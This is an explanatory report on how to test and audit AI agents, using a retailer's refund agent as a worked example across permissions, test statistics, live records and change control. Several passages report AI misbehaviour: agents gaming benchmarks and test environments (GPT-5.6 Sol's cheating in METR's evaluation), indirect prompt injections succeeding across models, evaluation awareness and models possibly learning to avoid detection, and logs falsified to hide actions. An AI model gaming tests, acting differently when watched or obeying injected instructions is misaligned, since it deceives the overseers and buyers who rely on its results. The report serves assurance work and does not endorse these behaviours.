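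They scored both with F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of unnecessary capabilities that the method flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both false alarms and misses lower it. A rule that flags every declared capability misses nothing, so its recall is 1. Its precision is 0.43, because 43% of the declared capabilities were unnecessary. That gives an F1 of 0.601, which a useful rule has to beat. The combined rules scored 0.654 and found 91% of the unnecessary capabilities. These numbers imply a precision of about 0.51, so roughly half of the flags were false alarms.

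The results differ a great deal between sources.

| Source | How the authors decided what was unnecessary | F1, flagging everything | F1, combined rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI, a framework for building agents | Two language models agreed | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n, a workflow tool | Two language models agreed | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| MCP servers, which offer tools to agents | Two language models agreed | 0.654 | 0.644 |
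| InjecAgent, a security benchmark | The benchmark's own lists of tools | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| SWE-agent, a coding agent | The agent did not use the capability in a recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| Synthetic configurations | The authors added the excess themselves | 0.763 | 0.842 |

The rules beat the trivial policy on four sources and fell just short of it on two. The highest score, 0.961 on the InjecAgent records, is one of the least informative, because the capability that the task needs always comes first in those records. A rule that looks only at the order of the list scores 1.000 on them. Zhao and colleagues found and reported this flaw in their own data, and a pooled score would have hidden it.

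The other labels have problems too. A coding agent may need a capability that it happened not to use in one run. The best method's lead over flagging everything held up under the paper's checks only for CrewAI and n8n, the two sources where the labelling models agreed least. The paper suggests having people check a sample of the labels, which would help show whether that lead is real.

The result gives some support for using rules to shorten a list before a person reviews it. It does not show that the rules would find excess permissions in a new deployment, as Zhao also warns in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. The test used declared configurations, and a rule that reads only a declaration cannot detect when the live credential allows more, even if the rule scores perfectly on the test.

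### What configuration cannot show

Zhao gives an invented example of an agent that summarises and emails a firm's documents. Its tool list lets it email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer, so an assessor can conclude that it has more access than it needs. Its configuration also includes an approval step, but the assessor can't tell from this whether a person approved every email in March, because the configuration doesn't record the emails sent.

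An assessor can sometimes conclude from a setting that an agent did not do something. If the payment system blocked every unapproved refund above $200 throughout March, and the agent had no other way to pay, then the agent made no such refund. Checking the setting once is not enough to conclude this, because the assessor needs to know that it stayed in force all month.

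## What can tests show, and why do public benchmark scores not show it?

The assessor has to run the refund agent and watch what it does when a customer lies about a return or the payment processor stops responding, because settings can't show this.

### Choosing the cases

If a test copied a typical day at the retailer, nearly all of its runs would be simple refunds, where little goes wrong. Hsu and colleagues want testers to balance routine work with situations likely to expose a failure. The table applies their main types of scenario to the refund agent.

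| Type of scenario | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | A customer returns a $60 kettle and the warehouse records it. | The agent refunds $60 to the original card. |
| At the boundary | A customer who has already had $150 back on an order asks for another $51. | An employee decides, because the total would reach $201. |
| Outside the domain | A customer wants to return a gift card. | The agent passes the case to an employee. |
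| Induced prohibited action | A customer insists on a refund to a different card. | The agent declines, and the payment system refuses if the agent tries. |
| Tool failure | The payment processor accepts a refund request but never confirms it. | The agent checks before trying again, so the customer gets one refund. |
| Conflicting instructions | The returns policy allows 30 days, but a promotional email promised 60. | The agent asks an employee. |
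| Delayed handoff | No employee answers for two days. | The refund waits. |
| Safe stop and recovery | Staff suspend the agent's credentials halfway through a batch of 20 refunds. | Payments stop at once, and nobody gets a second refund after the restart. |

A tester can draw further test cases from a list of the agent's unnecessary permissions, like the lists CatchBench's rules produce, by trying to make the agent use each one. The delayed handoff shows only that the agent waits. Separate tests are needed to check whether the employee then reviews the case properly.

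*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an agent handles tool failures by running the same tasks with and without injected faults, then dividing the success rate with faults by the success rate without them. If the refund agent succeeded in 90% of ordinary cases and 72% of cases where the processor timed out, its fault robustness would be 0.8. The paper uses the same ratio for reworded requests. The ratio should be reported with the original success rate, because an agent that fails half its tasks with or without faults would score a perfect 1.

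Hsu and colleagues also ask for a record of what the tests covered, with the gaps marked. If nobody tested a suspension halfway through a batch, the bank should be able to see that without inferring it from a list of results.

### Blocked attempts and attempts never made

Suppose testers run 400 conversations in which a customer demands a refund to a different card, and no such refund goes out. The agent may have declined every time. The tests would then not show whether the payment system blocks such refunds, because it never received a request for one. Or the agent may have requested 12 of these refunds, all of which the payment system refused. In that case, the control worked, but the agent tried to break the rule in 3% of conversations, and those refunds would have gone out if the control had been off.

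Hsu and colleagues therefore want test reports to include both attempted and blocked prohibited actions. In the second case, the payment system blocked all 12 attempts. In the first, there is no interception rate to report, so the clean result is evidence about the agent's behaviour but not about the control. To distinguish the two cases, the payment system must record the requests it refuses as well as those it pays.

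Testers can send prohibited requests straight to the payment system with the agent's credentials, without waiting for the agent to misbehave. They can vary the amount, the card and the timing, which matters more here than repeating the same request. A thousand requests for $201 on one afternoon would not have revealed that the running total reset at midnight.

### Why an average is not enough

The retailer's claim has two floors: no refund may break a prohibition, and at most 50 small refunds a month may lack a matching return. Suppose the agent passes 990 of 1,000 test cases, but in one of the ten failures it pays $180 to a stranger's card. That payment breaks a prohibition, so the agent fails the first floor despite its 99% average. The retailer could not issue a Profile under the method of Hsu and colleagues.

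Rabanser and colleagues reach a similar rule from the arithmetic of safety scores. Their score is

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. An agent that caused serious harm in 1% of its runs would score 0.99, which looks excellent but means 100 serious violations in 10,000 refunds. For this reason, safety is left out of the overall reliability score and treated as a hard constraint.

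### How much do clean runs show?

An agent can handle the same case correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, so a single pass is weak evidence. If the agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

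Any higher failure rate would produce a completely clean result less than 5% of the time.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in 10,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | About 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 30 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | About 10 |

So 300 runs without a failure are still compatible with 100 wrong refunds a month. One failure in those 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

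The retailer's second floor allows 50 unmatched refunds among 9,500 small ones, a rate of about 0.53%. The upper bound falls to that rate only after 568 clean runs. Even then, an agent whose true rate was exactly 0.53% would exceed 50 unmatched refunds in nearly half of all months by chance.

The first floor allows no failures. Tests can show that the agent has broken this floor, but they can't establish that it never will, because no number of runs can bring the bound to zero. The best evidence that the floor will be met is a rule in the payment system that rejects prohibited payments whatever the agent requests.

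A floor of zero also gives a retailer a reason to test less. An agent that breaks a prohibition once in 1,000 runs on average has a 90% chance of completing 100 runs without breaking it, but only a 5% chance of completing 2,995. The retailer and the assessor should therefore agree on the number of runs, as well as the floors, before testing starts. If a failure leads to a repair, the count should start again, preferably with new cases, because engineers can easily fix the case that failed without fixing the cause.

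### Success many times in a row

An agent that succeeds in 95% of runs has only a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of getting eight in a row right. A customer service team that uses it to process refunds in batches of eight should expect at least one mistake in about a third of batches.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines reliability in this sense, as success on every repeated run of a task, and distinguishes it from average success. Two agents that each succeed in half of their runs can differ in reliability. Suppose one always completes the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task. If each task is run three times, the first agent succeeds on all three runs for 50% of the tasks and the second for only 12.5%. The retailer could learn which cases to keep away from the first agent, but could do very little about the second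 because it might fail on any task.

The gap is large in practice too. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, gave agents three attempts at each task. On one group of 48 tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% and all three times on 31%. A vendor could truthfully quote the first figure as evidence of what the agent can do, but a buyer could infer very little from it about what the agent will do next time.

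### When the arithmetic breaks down

The bounds above assume that the runs are independent. Thirty runs of each of ten scenarios make 300 runs, but if the agent mishandles orders with two partial returns and no scenario includes one, all 300 runs will miss the fault. The bounds also assume that the mix of test cases resembles the live mix. Too many simple refunds make the agent look better than it is, and too many hard cases make it look worse. Testers can deal with this by reporting each type of case separately and weighting the results by how often the retailer sees that type.

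An attacker breaks both assumptions. Attackers choose their cases, learn from each refusal and repeat whatever works. If one message in 10,000 could trick the agent, a test of 3,000 random messages would miss it about 74% of the time. A fraudster who found that message could send it with every order, so a low failure rate with ordinary customers is little evidence that the agent is safe from attackers. Testing for attacks requires red-teaming, in which people or software search for failures.

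*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest such exercises. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In a public competition, 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 simulated scenarios covering tool use, coding and computer use. To succeed, an attack usually had to trigger a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model resisted every attack.

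Even if each attempt had only an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who tried 500 times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Successes in the competition rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, so there was no sign that the participants were running out of ideas.

The figures don't predict how often attacks succeed in the real world. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which is more than most attackers would know. But they had only one turn, so the results exclude attacks that build up over a longer exchange. Dziemian and colleagues present the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and all have newer successors. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition's organisers have continued it with new rounds through August 2026.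 The report also describes a three-week public challenge against agents in software that companies use in production.

For the retailer, the more important limitation is that an attack counted as successful when the agent took the harmful action in a simulation, so the rates don't show how many of those actions a deployer's own limits would have stopped. If 8% of attacks on a model succeed but the payment system blocks every prohibited refund, the retailer could lose less than it would with a model for which 1% succeed and no limit on refunds.

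### What a task benchmark scores

The same problem affects task benchmarks generally. Hsu and colleagues write that these benchmarks measure performance under conditions that the developer or benchmark body chose. A customer service benchmark would have its own simulated shop, payment tool and refund policy, and would usually lack the retailer's credentials, limits and approvals. The retailer's agent might even score lower because of its controls. If a simulated customer is owed a $450 refund, an agent that waits for an employee's approval may run out of time, while one that pays immediately completes the task.

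A product's benchmark score is still useful supporting evidence. A model that can't read an order correctly will make a poor refund agent under any controls, and a task benchmark is an easy way to find that out.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has identified similar limits. Automated benchmarks work best for structured, verifiable and stable tasks and less well in settings that change or involve people, according to a January 2026 NIST draft described in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026). Refund work involves customers, employees and a policy that changes. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes another NIST publication, which separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ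 and need different calculations. Even the wider figure covers only similar questions, and the retailer has to establish whether its cases are similar.

Agents with higher scores also aren't reliably more dependable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that accuracy improved over 24 months of releases, while reliability improved only a little. They didn't test adversarial attacks, so their results concern ordinary variation and faults. A retailer that switches to a better-scoring model therefore can't assume that its agent has become more consistent, and should repeat its own tests.

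### Can the scores themselves be trusted?

Whether a benchmark score applies elsewhere matters only if the agent earned it by doing the tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, examined whether ten popular agent benchmarks meet this condition. The team, based mainly at UC Berkeley, built an automated system that looks for ways to raise a score without doing the work. It found 219 distinct flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task.

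This shows that the benchmarks could be cheated under the rules of a normal run. It doesn't show that developers obtained their published scores this way, though some models have taken shortcuts. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, which copied about a quarter of its correct answers from solutions it found in the project's history. They also cite an audit in which OpenAI found flawed tests in more than half of a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version of the benchmark.

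Some of these faults can be repaired. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, Wang and colleagues reduced the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly 100% to under 10%. On two of the four, they closed within three rounds every hole their system could find, though it may have missed others. The retailer's own tests could have the same weaknesses. If the test environment lets the agent edit the file that records returned goods, the agent could make every refund match a recorded return.

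Scoring decisions can affect a test's result as much as the tasks do. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit research group, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden strategies, and METR detected more of this cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

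When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard method, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. The estimates for one model on one set of tasks therefore differ by a factor of more than 20, and METR considers none of them robust.

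METR settled its standard method before the result came in, which gives some protection against choosing the most flattering number. The retailer should likewise set its scoring rules before testing. The rules should state, for example, whether a run passes if the agent refunds the right amount but gets the approval by submitting the request under an employee's name. Most auditors would call that a control failure, but the run would pass if the score were based only on the final payment.

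### Agents that can tell they are in a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to recognise that it is in a test. Test environments often contain signs that they are not real. The retailer's might have customers named "Test User", order numbers in perfect sequence and a warehouse with no missing stock. If the agent behaves more carefully when it notices such signs than it would with real customers, then 300 clean runs set a bound on its failure rate in tests but not in live use.

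METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and reported substantial situational awareness. That doesn't establish how much the model's behaviour changed as a result, or in which direction. An agent that recognises a test might be more careful, or it might cut corners because no real customer can lose money.

METR also warns that future models with fewer visible faults could be a greater cause for concern, because they may have learned during training to avoid detection. It adds that a traditional evaluation before release can't rule this out, which would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. A retailer that buys its model from a vendor will almost certainly not have that access.

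Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from clean runs much more than the evidence from failures, because a prohibited action in a test still shows that the agent is capable of taking it. It has little effect on tests of limits outside the model. The payment system compares $201 with $200 in the same way whether or not the agent has recognised a test, provided that the live system uses the same rule. This is another reason to prefer a limit in the payment tool to one in the prompt.

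The retailer can make its tests harder for the agent to recognise. It could build cases from past orders with the customers' details changed, or have employees place real orders, return some of the goods and ask for refunds through the normal website. The second method is slow and expensive, so it would produce dozens of runs rather than thousands, but the agent would have very few clues that it was being tested.

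### From the test to production

Test results may not carry over to live use, partly because an agent may detect that it is being tested. Hsu and colleagues want each result to come with a statement of how closely the test matched the real deployment in tools, data, policies, access permissions, response times, failure conditions and population covered. The statement should also list known differences.

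For the retailer, a useful statement might be that the test used a copy of the payment system that always responded within a second, whereas the live one sometimes takes a minute in December. An assessor who read this would give little weight to the tests for double payments. The same difference would hardly affect a test of whether the agent can read the returns policy.

Customers are harder to simulate, because real ones lie, change their minds and send photographs of the wrong product. Tabassi and colleagues describe current simulations of human behaviour as poor proxies, and recommend controlled pilots, red-teaming and monitored trials with real users alongside contained tests. They also want test environments held back from development, so that an agent can't do well just because its developers used the test or its training data contained it.

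The retailer can check its tests' predictions with a pilot. Suppose the tests predict errors in 0.5% of refunds. If the agent then handles 2,000 live refunds while an employee reviews every one before payment, the retailer should expect about ten errors. If it finds 60, the tests have missed something important, and the retailer has learned this before losing any money. If it finds eight, it has some reason to trust the same tests next time. Tests that predict live results in this way have predictive validity, which Tabassi and colleagues say research on agents still needs to establish.

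A good match at launch also may not last. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on the validation of agents and related systems by their main concern. They put 105 under the agent's behaviour and only 14 under whether a system stays valid over time. The count measures the amount of research, not its quality, but it suggests that a retailer will find far more help with testing an agent in March than with deciding whether the results still hold in September. Sampling live records can help with that decision.

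### Attempts at better measurement

MLCommons has proposed an Agentic Product Maturity Ladder, a collection of benchmarks meant to help buyers decide whether a product can do a particular task reliably. It starts with scores on existing research benchmarks and continues with a series of questions.

| Level | Question about the agent |
|---|---|
| 1 Capable | Can it do the task? |
| 2 Bounded | Does it stay within the tasks it supports? |
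| 3a Confidential | Does it protect confidential information? |
| 3b Controlled | Does it act at the user's direction? |
| 3c Robust | Does it handle unusual circumstances appropriately? |
| 4 Secure | Does it resist attack? |
| 5 Reliable | Is it consistent and helpful? |

An agent has to do well enough at one level to be eligible for the next, so it can't make up for going outside its supported tasks by being very good at them. This requirement also saves money, because nobody has to build an expensive security benchmark for a task that no agent can yet perform. But if an agent stops at an earlier level, a buyer learns nothing about its resistance to attack, even though companies may deploy it anyway.

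The Ladder covers much more of what the retailer needs to know than a success rate does, but it still scores products rather than deployments. It also uses "controlled" in a different sense from the auditor's, and a refund agent shouldn't always follow its user's directions, since the user may be a customer demanding money. The Ladder's public table contains only illustrative figures; the real results are in an accompanying paper, and MLCommons plans to add more tasks. A shared test environment for deployments would be a further step.

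NIST has taken a different approach in its draft AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Each assessment puts a system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The draft covers many kinds of AI, including agents.

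The method starts with the organisation's objectives, then moves to what to measure, how to measure it and what the results mean. A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights supports this order because an organisation can become very good at showing that it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk. The retailer would start from its limit of 50 unmatched refunds and work towards a test for false returns. If it started from a popular benchmark, it might never test for them.

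This flexibility makes results harder to compare, since two retailers could both follow the method properly and still choose different objectives, cases and measures. The draft may also still change, as NIST only published it for comment on 7 August 2026 and closed the comment period on 6 October. International work is at a similarly early stage. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a network of government institutes completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026, while its members were still discussing open questions about how to evaluate agents.

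## What shows that controls kept working in live use?

On 1 April, the retailer claims that no refund in March broke a prohibition and that at most 50 small refunds had no matching return. Tests from February can't settle this, because the claim is about 10,000 real refunds. Auditors call those refunds the population, meaning all the items that a conclusion covers. The assessor can check a sample of them or every one.

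### Sampling the refunds

Suppose the assessor picks 60 of the 10,000 refunds at random, traces each one through the records and finds no exceptions. The formula for clean test runs also works for a random sample:

1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

So about 490 of March's refunds could have been exceptions, and a sample of 60 would still be clean 5% of the time. One exception among the 60 would raise the bound to about 7.7%. The retailer's floor allows only 50 unmatched refunds, so a clean sample of 60 is very weak evidence that the retailer met it. If 100 refunds were unmatched, twice the limit, the sample would still be clean 55% of the time.

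Random samples are also bad at finding brief faults. If engineers switched off the $200 limit for two days, about 32 of the month's 500 large refunds would fall on those days, and a sample of 60 would include none of them 82% of the time. The assessor could find the two days with much less work by checking the payment system's history of setting changes, provided that the engineers can't edit it. The assessor could then examine every refund from those days.

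Sampling is still useful for questions that need a person's judgment, such as whether a photograph of a broken kettle justified a refund. But the sample has to come from the group the question is about. Only about three of 60 refunds drawn from the whole month would exceed $200, so an assessor asking about large refunds should sample from the 500 above that amount.

### Matching every refund

Amounts, cards and order numbers are already in databases, so software can compare all 10,000 refunds. The assessor matches the agent's log against the payment system's record in both directions. Tracing each refund from the log to the payment record tests whether the logged refunds happened (occurrence), and tracing each one from the payment record to the log tests whether the log includes every refund (completeness).

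Suppose the agent's log lists 9,970 refunds, the payment record lists 10,000, and 9,965 appear in both. Five logged refunds never went out, and 35 payments are missing from the log. An assessor who sampled only from the log could not find those 35, even if they checked all 9,970 entries.

Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, expresses coverage as a ratio:

C = M / N_expected

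N_expected is the number of events that should have a record, and M is the number of those that have a valid one. The agent's log covers 9,965 of the 10,000 expected events, or 99.65%. Brömme warns against taking N_expected only from the log under examination, because a missing event would then be left out of both the numerator and the denominator. The retailer's log would then score 100%, and so would a log that left out half the refunds.

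Full matching removes sampling uncertainty, but a matched pair shows only that the agent logged a payment and the payment system made it. The assessor needs the warehouse's record to find out whether the goods came back. If the agent can also issue store credit through another system, those refunds may appear in neither record.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao gives a rule for turning such records into a verdict. For a claim that every action in scope met a stated policy, there are three possible verdicts:

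- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one authenticated action broke the policy.
- Supported: there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and every action conformed.
- Undecidable: neither of these holds, and the assessor names the record that is missing.

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. One $450 refund without approval contradicts the claim that an employee approved every large refund, while supporting the claim requires an approval for all 500. When the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the assessor must also know that the approval system's log is complete for the relevant period, since the approval might be in a missing part of the log.

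The retailer's other floor tolerates some exceptions, so the rule needs a small change. It takes 51 confirmed unmatched refunds to contradict that part of the claim. If the assessor confirms 45 and can't resolve another 20, the verdict is undecidable.

A retailer with bad records could prefer a verdict of "undecidable" to a contradiction. Zhao partly addresses this by having the auditor report a lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. The bank can go further and treat "undecidable" as a reason not to rely on the claim, which seems sensible when the retailer was responsible for keeping the records.

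### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao applies the rule to the invented firm whose agent summarises and emails documents. Zhao made up the records for teaching, and nobody ran an agent.

The firm's policy requires every email with an attachment that the agent sends outside the firm to fall within a grant, a permission that a signed-in person approved before the email was sent. The grant specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The claim is that all such emails in March met the policy. The evidence comes from the agent's own log and the logs of the authorisation server, which issues grants, and the mail gateway, which every outside email must pass through.

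| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration contains no record of emails sent. |
| B | Three logs that agree on one email's recipient and attachment, with an approval four seconds before delivery | This email met the policy. The rest of March is still open. |
| C | A delivered email with a confirmation from the agent's chat window, and a complete server log with no grant for it | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted. |
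| D | An email with no grant in the agent's log, and a server log that lost the relevant hour during a storage migration | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A signed agent log that lists three emails, and a gateway log that lists four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

Neither the email in state C nor the one in state D has a grant in any surviving record. The two states get different verdicts because the server's log is complete in C but is missing an hour in D. Reporting a violation in D would be a mistake, since a person may have approved the email during that hour.

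The policy requires a grant from the authorisation server, but in State C the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation. Somebody may well have clicked "confirm" and meant to send the file. The verdict covers only whether the policy was met, not what that person intended.

The valid signature in State E shows that the three entries are authentic but gives no information about the fourth email. The agent may have sent it without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao's remedy is to have the gateway record which software sent each email.

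The case shows how to apply the rule but can't show how well the rule works on real records. Zhao did not test this, but suggests doing so by planting known violations, deleting some of the records and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### Three conditions for support

Zhao also proves that support can be impossible if any of three conditions is missing. The proof compares two possible versions of the same month. In the first, the retailer's agent makes two large refunds, both with approval. In the second, it also makes a third large refund without approval and leaves it out of its log. An assessor who has only the agent's log sees the same entries in both versions, so a rule that answered "supported" would be right about the first version and wrong about the second. A sound rule, meaning one that never gives a wrong verdict, therefore has to answer "undecidable" in both.

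The first condition is coverage, which means the assessor needs evidence that would reveal any action missing from the agent's log. This evidence usually comes from an independent record, which neither the agent nor the team running it writes or can alter. The payment processor's record serves this purpose for refunds because it would contain the third payment. The retailer also lets its agent email customers, but it doesn't name an independent record of those emails in its claim. To make claims about them, it would need records from something like its mail gateway.

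The second condition is that the approval must be tied to the action's details. If the log shows only that an employee approved a refund for order 7134, the employee may have approved $250 before the agent paid $450. The approval has to name the amount and the card, and a system outside the agent's control has to record it. Otherwise the records could be the same even if nobody approved the $450. One approval can still cover a batch of refunds if it lists the details of each. Approval records can't show whether the employee thought about those details.

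The third condition treats completeness and integrity separately. A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries. Software can protect integrity with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so that a later edit breaks the chain. Giving a hash to an outside party also makes it hard to rewrite the whole chain unnoticed. But if the agent never writes an entry for the third refund, the log is incomplete even though the chain is intact. Brömme likewise says that outside copies of a hash show that a record existed by a certain time but not that it captured everything.

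The proofs depend on a simple model of who can do what:

- The agent and the team running it may leave actions out of their records, but they never record an action that didn't happen.
- Independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and the agent's team cannot change those records.
- An approval recorded under an employee's account came from that employee.

Assuming that the log's writer never invents actions may favor the retailer, which makes the negative result stronger. If a log can't support a claim when its writer only omits actions, it also can't when the writer may invent them. The other two assumptions are more likely to be a problem, because they fail if the agent's developers also administer the payment system or if the agent can act under an employee's login.

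The standard in the proofs is also stricter than the one auditors normally use, because a sound rule can never be wrong, while reasonable assurance accepts a small risk of error. An auditor might accept a self-written log for a harmless agent, but it is hard to see how they would estimate the risk of error without any independent record. Meeting the three conditions isn't enough either, because somebody still has to show that no action could bypass the independent record.

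### An experiment with false logs

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the difference between integrity and completeness on real agent software. They added a hash chain to the log that aider, a harness for coding agents, keeps of its own runs. Then they made aider write false records while it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, so it flagged none of the false records.

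The researchers also kept a log outside the harness, in which a separate process recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, every program started, and every file changed. Comparing the two logs in both directions flagged all 28.

The hash chain's failure follows from how hash chains work, and the researchers knew in advance what was false. Their later tests are better evidence that the outside log would help an auditor. In one, they fixed the matching rules before the runs and examined one record at a time. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or rewritten entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. An earlier test caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. That number fell to one only after they added exceptions written partly after reading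 the records.

Logs can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. The released version of SWE-agent, another coding harness, left tool calls out of its log on 19 of 28 runs. When the model sent several calls in one reply, or a call that the harness rejected, the harness recorded neither the reply nor its own refusal. Every entry in the log was true, and Dai and colleagues noticed the gap only because they had the outside log.

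Careful reading did not reliably detect altered records. The best model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%, respectively. The team also had a language model inspect the code of 16 agent frameworks, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

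The outside log also had gaps. When the researchers made a harness report to both the model and the log that a failed test had passed, the recorded conversation contained the same false result. The process record revealed the failure in all 11 runs in which a test had failed. A model that knew the matching rules also got 35 false entries past the check by repeating genuine sentences, until the researchers changed one line of the check. The experiments covered five coding harnesses and 14 tasks of at most seven minutes, so they provide little evidence about agents that run for weeks.

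The researchers also assumed that whoever ran the outside log was honest. They checked this by retrieving the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, all of which matched. The retailer is in a similar position with refunds, because the payment processor is a separate company whose records the retailer can't rewrite.

### Records of actions or the model's reasoning?

The reasoning that many models write out before they act may not accurately explain what happened. An annex to the Financial Stability Board's draft on AI in finance acknowledges that the reasoning a model displays may differ from the steps it actually used. According to AIUC, the same draft relies on such reasoning in three places. It treats logs of the reasoning as enhanced documentation, refers to tracing an agent's full reasoning path, and describes monitoring that records the reasoning at each autonomous decision.

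AIUC asked the Board to resolve this by relying on execution records. For a refund, these would include the order that the agent read, the payment request with its amount and card, the credential it used, the result of the limit check, any approval and the payment itself. An assessor can compare most of these with a record from outside the agent. If the agent writes "I confirmed that the kettle was returned", the useful evidence is the warehouse's entry for the kettle. AIUC adds that storing the agent's reasoning word for word can create privacy, security and legal privilege problems.

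AIUC would still allow summaries of the reasoning as unverified explanations, which seems right. If the refund agent wrote that it would split a payment to stay under the limit, the assessor would have a strong reason to examine that order. But harmless reasoning is very weak evidence that the agent behaved well.

The three models tested in *Hearsay* had trouble distinguishing the agent's own words from other evidence. Dai and colleagues asked them to cite passages from each log and mark those that rested on something other than the agent's own words. The share of citations they marked was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than a mechanical check supported. When the team asked one model just to describe the 14 runs with an invented sentence, it quoted that sentence as the agent's own report every time. An assessor who uses a model to read logs should therefore label each passage with its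 writer before giving it to the model.

### When does a conclusion expire?

Whether the bank can still rely in April on a verdict from March depends on what has changed since. Hsu and colleagues divide changes into those that void a Profile, those that require a partial retest and those that don't affect the claim. Changes that normally void a Profile include a new domain, a class of action with more serious consequences, the loss of a critical control and a change to the model or harness that could alter the tested behaviour.

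AIUC recommends tracing each change to the risks, controls, tests and approvals it affects. It generally prefers a targeted reassessment if the institution can show that the rest of the deployment is unaffected. If a change takes the agent outside its approved boundary, the institution should revisit the decision to deploy before expanding the agent's use.

The table applies these ideas to the refund agent. The classifications are a matter of judgment.

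| Change | Likely effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|
| The agent gets a tool that issues store credit. | Void, because it adds a kind of payment that nobody assessed |
| Staff stop comparing refunds with returns. | Void, because a critical control is gone |
| The vendor replaces the model. | Void until the retailer repeats its tests of the agent's behaviour. The test of the $200 limit may still stand. |
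| The payment processor changes how it reports a timeout. | Partial retest of the cases with tool failures |
| Fraudsters start sending convincing fake return receipts. | Partial retest with new attacks, although nothing in the deployment changed |
| The retailer redesigns a web page that the agent never reads. | None |

The row on fake receipts reflects AIUC's list of material changes, which includes changes in the threat environment, near misses and newly discovered capabilities. A retailer that watched only its own settings would overlook all three.

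Hsu and colleagues do not say which changes need a full evaluation and which need only limited retesting. The retailer could therefore call an inconvenient change minor, so it should agree with the assessor on how to classify changes before any occur. The draft also suggests that a Profile could lapse after a fixed number of days unless someone renewed it with fresh evidence. This would cost more but give some protection against changes that nobody noticed. The draft gives no evidence that the one-month limit in its worked examples is the right length.

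An agent depends on many things its owner doesn't control, so changes that affect it can go unnoticed. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, describe how an agent can silently get worse when a model, tool, data source or permission changes, even if nobody edits the agent. In one case, an employee-built agent in the legal department of a large aerospace company had begun to handle sensitive work. Somebody asked how anyone would find out if it stopped working correctly, and nobody could answer.

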